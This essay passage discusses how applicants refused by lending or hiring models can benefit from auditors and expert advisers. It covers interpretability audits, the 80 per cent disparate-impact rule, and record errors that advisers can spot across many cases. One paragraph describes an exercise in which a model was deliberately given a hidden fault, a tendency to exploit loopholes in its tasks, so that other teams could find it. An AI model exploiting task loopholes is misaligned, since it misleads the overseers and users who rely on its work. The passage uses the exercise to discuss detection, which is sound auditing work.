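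An applicant can also benefit from someone else's knowledge of a model. Suppose an auditor with access to the weights examines the lender's language model. The auditor finds that applicants' names affect its decisions, confirms this by editing the model's activity, and requires the lender to correct the fault. The lender then reruns 10,000 old applications, finds 300 refused applications that the corrected model would have approved, and makes those applicants new offers. They can benefit without knowing what a feature is, or even that anyone has looked inside the model.

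Amodei describes a similar exercise at Anthropic, though not with loans. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that these tools can help with an audit, but not that an audit would have failed without them.

Auditors also need to know where to look, because they can miss a serious problem if they rely on the usual warning signs. Vredenburgh mentions a rule of thumb from American employment law, under which discrimination is a concern if a protected group's selection rate is 80 per cent or less of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose a hiring model has a gap of 11 percentage points between two groups, as Mistral Small did. If it invites 50 per cent of one group and 39 per cent of the other to interview, the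 lower rate is 78 per cent of the higher, and the rule flags it. If it invites 80 and 69 per cent, the ratio is 86 per cent and the rule doesn't flag it, although the second group still gets 11 fewer interviews per hundred applicants.

This indirect route requires the vendor to give the auditor access, someone to have the power to make the lender act, and the lender to reopen old decisions. If the lender corrects only future decisions, the people it has already refused gain nothing unless they apply again.

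The free experts that Vredenburgh proposes might expose the falsely recorded missed payment in the running example, which an audit of the model would not. She compares them to welfare caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people who received a "failure to cooperate" notice no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing.

An expert who advises many people can also notice patterns that none of them could see alone. Suppose 40 applicants bring their refusals to the same adviser. Twelve of the files list a missed payment to the same card company in the same month, and all twelve people have bank statements showing that they paid. The adviser, who needed to see the files but not the model, now has good evidence of a fault in the card company's records and can ask the company to correct them for everyone.
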